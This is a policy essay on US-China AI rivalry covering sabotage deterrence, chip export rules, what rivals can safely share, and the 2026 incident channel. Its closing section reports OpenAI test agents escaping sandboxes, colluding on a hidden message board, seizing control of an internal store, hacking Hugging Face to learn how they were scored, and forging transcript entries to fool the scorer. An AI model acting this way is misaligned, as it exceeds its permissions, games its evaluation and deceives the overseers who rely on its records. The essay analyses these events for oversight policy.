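The country that is behind might not accept its position. Katzke and Futerman expect a state to consider attacking its rival's data centres if it fears total defeat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google chief) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) propose using the danger of such attacks to keep the peace.

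Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none tries. An insider might quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, hackers could attack the power supply or the cooling, and missiles would be the last resort. They still favour competing in AI's ordinary uses, and they want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous groups.

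For the threat to work, a rival has to see the project and judge its progress well enough to act in time. It must also be able to attack something whose loss would set the project back by months. Both sides need a rough idea of what would trigger an attack, and a state that avoids those triggers has to believe its rivals will leave it alone. Large data centres suit these conditions because satellites can see them and they need enormous amounts of electricity, but model weights and research ideas don't, because people can copy and hide them.

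Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thinks that rivals would struggle to monitor AI progress closely enough. A better training method could bring a sudden advance without any new buildings, and spies might miss such an advance or report one that hadn't happened. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in 2025 that the leading developers' security is too weak to hide a major project from a determined intelligence service. That may be true today, but a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to strengthen that security.

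The trigger is also hard to define, because AI takes over research gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* singles out the stage when AI systems improve AI without people, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness about the trigger. But the ambiguity in nuclear deterrence is mostly about how a state would respond to an attack it could plainly see. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, based on an estimate of what a rival's software will soon be able to do.

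*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection of essays (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), raises other objections. In it, James Fearon argues that AI will not let any state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, coming second in AI is less disastrous than Bessent suggests. A rival would then have less reason to risk war over a data centre, which would make the threat behind MAIM hard to believe.

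Karl Mueller answers in the same collection that beliefs matter more than technical facts. A government that wrongly expects its rival to disarm it may still attack. The first way he lists for a state to discourage such an attack is to harden and hide its AI facilities, which would defeat MAIM. He also notes that many attacks could stay secret, which makes them hard to deter by threatening punishment. The possibility of secret attacks also means that a nervous government might blame a rival when a training run fails for ordinary reasons, as training runs often do.

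Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that sabotage could escalate, so they want states to make clear in advance what each step might lead to, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would limit the damage, but they require two hostile governments to discuss how they would attack each other, which may be no easier than discussing safety.

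Anthropic hopes that an overwhelming American lead would deter Chinese aggression, whereas under MAIM a growing lead could provoke sabotage if Beijing saw it as a bid for dominance. No country has yet had a large enough lead to test either view.

### Can a country slow down and stay ahead?

Amodei wants AI companies to pace their development and the United States to keep its lead over China. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes it as a call for the world's major developers to slow down or temporarily pause, and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Amodei returned to the subject in September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". One of his reasons, given in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is that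 governments move far more slowly than the technology.

He told ChinaTalk that Chinese developers' ability to keep making near-frontier models would depend on how many chips they could get. His colleague Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The January essay reconciles the two positions. Amodei proposes to hold authoritarian countries back for a few years by denying them chips. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully, with common rules to stop their companies from racing one another. The two positions are consistent as long as the slowdown uses up less time than the lead provides.

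Chip controls could lengthen the lead somewhat. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting it abroad and another 7% through smuggling. If the United States stopped both completely, China would lose about two-fifths of the expected total. Under Astral Codex Ten's rule that a tenfold difference in compute is worth one to two years, that loss would add roughly three to five months to a seven-month lead. The total of 10 to 12 months only just reaches the bottom of Anthropic's target. The calculation is crude and leaves out a crackdown on distillation and anything Chinese engineers might do to compensate.

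Amodei's two aims are harder to combine when pacing requires China's agreement, because a mutual slowdown would keep China in second place. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each side. Suppose it is now worth 4 to the leader and 2 to the country behind, with the other payoffs unchanged. The leader then prefers mutual restraint to racing alone once the probability of disaster passes 20%, but the country behind prefers it only above 60%.

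Anthropic thinks a large lead would help here, since it would give the US more influence over China's safety practices and let democracies negotiate on favourable terms. Xiao blames expanding US sanctions for much of the lack of progress. Both could be partly right. A large lead may persuade a rival government to negotiate, but the measures that create the lead make that government less willing to trust what it is told.

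Some proposals try to keep open both staying ahead and slowing down together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their letter also calls for tools that can confirm a slowdown is real and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP) took up the idea and recommends that Congress make it possible to build data centres in the United States while the government works with China on joint guidelines and prepares ways to check that they are followed. This could let the United States keep its advantage for now and still be ready for a mutual slowdown later.

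### The chip rule of November 2026

Events in November gave a first, limited indication of whether Washington can tighten chip controls and keep talking with Beijing. Many Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this.

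A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip speed. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates that to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. It is also roughly 760 of the older H100s, which would take more than nine years to train the trillion-weight model described earlier. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power to run ordinary services, but not enough at any one site to train a frontier model.

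The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres, and it requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing time, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority.

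China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" the next day. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, and the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Yet the summit went ahead on 19 November, and China's account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders wanted people involved in any military decision made with AI. He also said the United States would keep restricting chip sales, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

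Five days later China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Letting the suspension lapse would have been the easiest way to retaliate. Chipmakers need these materials, and China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium.

So the new controls did not end the dialogue, which counts against the claim that Washington must choose between controls and dialogue. But Beijing had other reasons to be patient. Xi faces a party congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with Trump. Trump had also just helped to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of chip controls, as Nvidia's chief executive. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that China was waiting for the United States to decide what it wanted and still had "many options".

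The rule may not have been part of a considered plan either. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes it to the scandal that had led Huang to resign earlier that month. On the other hand, Bessent reportedly pushed the rule through and says he manages the AI relationship with China, so one official was involved in both the controls and the talks. How much the controls hurt China will depend on how strictly the United States enforces them. Beijing also keeps its leverage, because it has suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States but not lifted it. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the new suspension ends on 27 January 2027.

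## What can rivals share safely, and what have the United States and China agreed?

A government that wants to discuss safety with a rival while staying ahead of it has to decide what it can safely reveal. Sharing some safety work gives away almost nothing, but sharing other work could help the rival build better models or show it where to attack. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in 2024, and they have so far agreed on much less than they could safely share.

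### Four risks of sharing

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judge joint safety research by four risks. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might also expose secrets that aren't about AI, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use.

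Safety research can also make AI more capable, because a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes models better products as well as less likely to give harmful answers. Even harmless joint work can help a rival, because the people involved pick up skills from each other. Bucknall and colleagues point out that American companies' joint ventures in China gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost.

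They apply the test to four kinds of work. Verification research is the search for ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much compute was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
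|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation between rivals because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification research comes next. Its main dangers are that inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and that a state helping to design a checking tool might hide a flaw in it that lets the state fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

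Evaluations are riskier to share because testers try to draw out a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it could be. Sharing their methods may also help a rival improve its models. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one such method. It improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models. Tests for biological or cyber abilities also contain expert knowledge that governments guard, although tests for false or biased answers do not.

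This complicates the American proposals to compare tests for dangerous abilities. Keeping the test questions secret, as Knight and Singer suggest, would help. If technical exchanges still prove too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss their broader approaches to testing instead. Both precautions make sense, but each side would learn less.

The ratings are preliminary judgements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. None of the 22 authors works at a Chinese institution. Chinese officials might rate verification as far riskier if they expect American inspectors to collect intelligence.

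### Two proposals put to the test

Suppose American and Chinese officials draft a short shared definition of an AI incident, a severity scale and a list of facts that a report should contain. Both sides would already know everything in the document, so it would not make any model more capable or help China catch up. It need not expose secrets, as long as the drafters leave out which networks each country is most worried about. Neither side would touch the other's systems, so neither would have a chance to plant a backdoor.

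A state could still push for wording that suits it. China, for example, might want the definition to include a chatbot that spreads banned political views. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese companies and officials have sometimes used international technical standards to their own advantage, but describe this as the exception. Even with this risk, the proposal is easily safe enough for rivals to cooperate on.

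The United States and China could build a shared computing centre for safety research, much as European states built the CERN physics laboratory. Some safety experiments need very large models, and few academics can afford to run them. The same computers could also train more capable models, but Bucknall and colleagues think the effect on worldwide progress would be small because so much computing power already exists elsewhere.

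The effect on the gap between the two countries could be larger, because Chinese researchers would gain access to chips that American export controls deny them. Sharing the machines would make misuse easier to notice, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues do not rate this danger higher. But engineers who connected the centre to existing national systems might have to reveal how those systems work. A participant could also tamper with the equipment or use it to develop cyberweapons.

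The United States could hardly accept this while it is trying to limit China's computing power. But the objection applies only to some infrastructure. Inspect, the British government's software for testing models, is freely available, and a Chinese laboratory could use it without learning anything about British networks.

### What Cold War rivals told each other

The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. By the early 1960s its engineers had developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from setting off a weapon. The locks were meant to stop a thief or a rogue officer from starting a nuclear war. A Soviet officer could have started one just as easily, so the United States shared the basic designs with Moscow.

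When the United States shared information about its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union, it withheld the codes and warhead designs. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the exchange was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing accidents, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure influenced them. By the 1990s the technology was more complex and more closely tied to weapon design. The United States reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with it, for fear of revealing too much.

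The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a different problem, which was how to measure the size of underground nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit these tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States had not ratified the treaty, largely because its officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. Seismologists can estimate the size of an explosion from how much it shakes distant ground. But hard rock carries seismic waves better than soft rock, so the same explosion looked bigger at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than at the American one in Nevada.

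In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Nevada test site, and in September American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Comparing this measurement with the seismic readings also helped scientists interpret other tests from a distance. Each host let the visitors measure the explosion but hid the bomb's design. In 1990 the two governments signed new rules for checking tests, and the 1974 treaty came into force. The experiment contributed to this, as did a great improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow.

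The two cases match the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make both harder to repeat. Many AI safety methods also make the product better, while a lock did not make a bomb more powerful. American engineers also had a working lock. Sheehan writes that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so neither country has a finished solution to share.

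The scientists of 1988 measured a single number against a limit that both governments had accepted fourteen years earlier. AI has no such limit, and no single number measures how dangerous a model is. Compute is at best a rough guide, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount. Private companies also own most frontier models, whereas the two governments owned the bombs, so Washington would need those companies' help to share much of what they know about safety.

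### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for one day in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. The Americans wanted to discuss dangerous models and raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official who later joined Anthropic, helped lead the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the other side, and American observers complained that China had sent diplomats to a discussion that needed technical experts.

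Biden and Xi got further when they met in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden's term ended. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's official summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This was the two countries' first joint step on AI and nuclear arms, and it came when their official nuclear talks had stalled.

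Bucknall and colleagues say the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. The White House's wording is narrower. It would still allow software to analyse warning data and recommend an attack, as long as a person made the final decision. In the false alarm of 1983, Petrov had to recognise that the warnings were false. An officer today could have full control of the decision and still get it wrong because a machine gave him false information. Neither government offered a way to check the pledge.

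### The incident channel of September 2026

After Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to return to official talks by setting up a dialogue on AI. Economic officials did much of the preparation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed how the two countries could notify each other of AI threats.

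The results came at the end of Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House | Chinese government |
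|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Contact over incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

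The two lists match so closely on substance that officials had probably negotiated the wording. They differ on the name. According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing attached importance to the American position on the term and respected it. Beijing did not adopt the term. The name itself matters little, but the episode shows that the White House may report an agreement where China has only declined to object.

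The leaders disagreed more seriously about the purpose of the talks. Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two governments should use the talks to jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*.

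Trump rejected any sharing of the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at one to two years, well above the seven months Epoch AI had measured, and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His worry about losing the lead is a good objection to a shared computing centre, but it hardly applies to an emergency telephone line.

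Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, VOA reported. The two sides also promised at the summit that their militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. If an AI agent broke into a military network, officers might need that link as well as the AI channel.

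### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives China's account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China also announced that the two sides would cooperate more on AI. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the meeting, so the American version comes mainly from interviews.

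Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes all three versions. The first covers any military decision SI makes, the second only major actions, and the third only the start of major operations.

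A commander who orders an attack with drones that choose their own targets meets the last of Bessent's standards, because a person started the operation. But software is deciding whom to kill, which breaks the rule about "any military decisions". Taken literally, that rule would also forbid the automatic guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and neither country is likely to switch those off. A ban on autonomy in major actions is more realistic, but it depends on what "major" means. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier.

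Xi probably did agree to something of this kind, since it fits the Lima statement and his own government reported that he called for human control. But his call was general, and the published Chinese accounts omit Bessent's rule about military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Until Beijing confirms the understanding or the two governments publish a text, it is best to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

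Trump described the outcome more broadly. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At the White House the next day he announced "joint guardrails". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), a republished Epoch Times article, reports these remarks without describing the guardrails. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

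Trump's remarks after Shenzhen do not contradict his administration's rejection of global AI regulation. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to govern the technology centrally. Newsbomb's *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία* relays a September 2026 CNN analysis that still described Trump as rejecting global controls. Two governments can warn each other about accidents, or each adopt its own rules, without giving an international body power over American companies.

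Later on 19 November, Vladimir Putin joined the two leaders for the three countries' first summit. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The points listed in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) do not include AI. The declaration would have been an obvious place for the United States and China to repeat the Lima pledge and for Russia to join it.

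As of early December, Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The State Department announced in November that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not confirmed it at the time, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). Around the start of December, Trump said that Xi was coming, AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports. On 4 December he told reporters that China would be represented but did not say by whom, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026).

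The 2026 G20 summit's agenda does not favour AI rules. Trump said in 2025 that the summit would deal with affordable energy, new technologies and the removal of burdensome regulations, according to TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* (2025). The two leaders could still discuss the incident channel in a private meeting.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The September announcement did not specify when the channel would open, what counts as an incident or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Neither government appears to have supplied these details by early December. It is also unclear whether officials held the round of talks due in November, or whether the two governments counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that round.

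The most basic gap is the lack of a threshold for notification. Experts who spoke to VOA differed on where it should be. Paul Triolo, the technology analyst who wants a crisis mechanism, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

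In 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to call Beijing. Chan's trigger probably would not have required a call unless the break-in had also disrupted care. A low threshold could produce so many calls that officials stop taking them seriously, but with a high one they might hear nothing until a fault had already caused a disaster.

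Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons. The distinction is useful, but officials may not know in the first hours whether an incident is an accident or an attack. A workable threshold for alerting leaders would therefore have to depend on what had happened, and officials could determine the motive later.

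Governments also have to hear about incidents before they can report them. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report incidents to their own governments. China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but an AI system can misbehave without breaching a network. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force is still considering whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches.

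Neither country has publicly named an office for the channel. Triolo expects it to need technical staff, who could work at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. CAISSI has the right expertise but very little money or authority. The Force has the president's attention, but an intelligence chief runs it, and Chinese officials may hesitate to tell him about a failure at one of their own companies. Bessent negotiated the channel, but his department, the Treasury, has no particular expertise in rogue software.

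The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in the 1980s. Under a 1987 agreement, each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center with a permanent staff and a direct link to the other. The next year they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Both sides knew what counted as a launch and which office had to send the notice. AI incidents are harder to define and usually come without warning, but they also require an office that is always open.

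A channel is also useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. Beijing has tended to treat such contact as a sign of good relations, something it can withhold when relations are bad. Triolo thinks the AI channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

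If a Chinese company's agent entered the network of an American electricity supplier, China could usefully say when the intrusion began, which computers the agent was using, how to recognise its traffic and whether the company had shut it down. China could share all of this without revealing the model's weights or how the company trained it. The weakness that let the agent in would be harder to share safely. The supplier would need to know about it to fix it, but the explanation might also describe a technique that works on other networks. If the Americans replied that the agent had reached a particular control room, they would tell China which of their defences had failed.

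The two governments could settle much of this beforehand with a short standard form. They might also have to promise not to use a notification as grounds for sanctions, since a company that expects punishment has a reason to hide its mistakes. Writing such a form, and deciding when to use it, is the kind of protocol work that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky, so fear of helping a rival is a poor explanation for the absence of these rules. Officials may not have finished them yet, since the channel was only ten weeks old in early December.

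### Scientists' dialogues and action in parallel

Some contact takes place outside government, in "Track II" dialogues where academics, former officials and company researchers meet but cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. In one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, prominent Western and Chinese scientists have issued joint statements. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they named several things that no AI system should do, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Later that year, in Venice, they called for research on verification.

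These statements show that experts in both countries can agree on what to fear, and do not show that either government agrees. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as a promising area for cooperation, but their judgement is not fully independent of the Venice statement. Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in the dialogues, is one of Bucknall's co-authors, and two others work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings.

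Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. In 2024, while formal nuclear talks were stalled, American scholars and retired officials kept meeting Chinese academics. According to Asia Financial, the Chinese participants said that their country's nuclear policy had not changed and that Western assessments were exaggerated. But the other side learns little new from such meetings if academics repeat their government's position.

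Ordinary research may have spread more knowledge than either kind of dialogue. American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers still have no foreign co-authors.

Under Sheehan's proposal for "AI safety in parallel," officials would discuss the sensitive subjects, such as new threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities, and Track II groups would discuss the rest. He thinks the decisions each country makes at home will have the most effect. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has a similarly modest aim for the official dialogue. He told VOA that the easiest place to start is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

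Sheehan does not expect these meetings to create trust. If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, the Americans cannot simply believe them. But he argues that a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a problem and worked on it. This requires people in the room who can answer technical questions, which was a difficulty in Geneva.

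Learning in conversation that Chinese engineers understand a danger should make Chinese restraint seem somewhat more likely, because a government that doesn't see a risk has no reason to slow down for it. But a government can also understand a risk and decide to take it. Sheehan recognises this, and would combine what he hears with an analysis of China's interests. He treats binding agreements as a bonus, and concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

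## How can AI developers be made to show what they are doing?

Through an incident channel, the American and Chinese governments can share only what companies have told them. Outsiders have several ways to find out what a developer knows. The weakest is to read what the developer chooses to publish, because the reader has to trust the developer completely. Each of the following methods requires a little less trust than the one before: legal duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, official powers to demand information, third-party audits, and evaluators who work inside the company. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 make a good test of these methods, because it is now possible to compare what happened with what each method would have revealed.

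### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a test in which AI agents try to break into software by exploiting a specified weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they escaped through Artifactory, an internal store from which they could fetch software.

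OpenAI gave its account of the events in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs begin leaving notes for one another in Artifactory |
| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
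| 5 July | Artifactory has crashed, and staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after rebuilding Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own systems |
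| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI disclosed facts that embarrass it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI concedes that early signals could have led to a faster response. The staff who handled the alert of 27 June knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for detecting such incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. A company can't disclose what its leaders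 haven't learned, so its reports to outsiders depend partly on how well information reaches those leaders.

Readers have to take other claims in the report on trust. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but only OpenAI has the data to test it.

### What the outside investigators added

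METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, published their own analysis on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

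The investigators also changed the accepted explanation of the motive. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Between 30% and 40% of the programs in ExploitGym are impossible to break in the intended way, and agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could forge the right answers, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore have done little to prevent the attack, though removing the impossible tasks might have helped a lot.

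The agents had also built a tool that let them appear to run one command while running another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries made this way. The entries the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But the finding affects every method that relies on a developer's records, because an honest company could now hand over complete records that its own AI has falsified.

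OpenAI set narrow terms for the investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from that week. The scope excluded the notes that agents had left in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its plans for fixing them. The investigators could not question the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

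OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because the investigators' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another objected that nobody outside OpenAI had examined how the agents came to control its computers. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the data proved insufficient, and that the result was much better than a company report alone.

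Both sides have a point. OpenAI's report covers the months before the attack and the company's response, while the investigators describe the scale, the motive and the falsified records. But no outsider checked why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the warnings, and the answer may matter most for preventing another case.

### The Medicare portal

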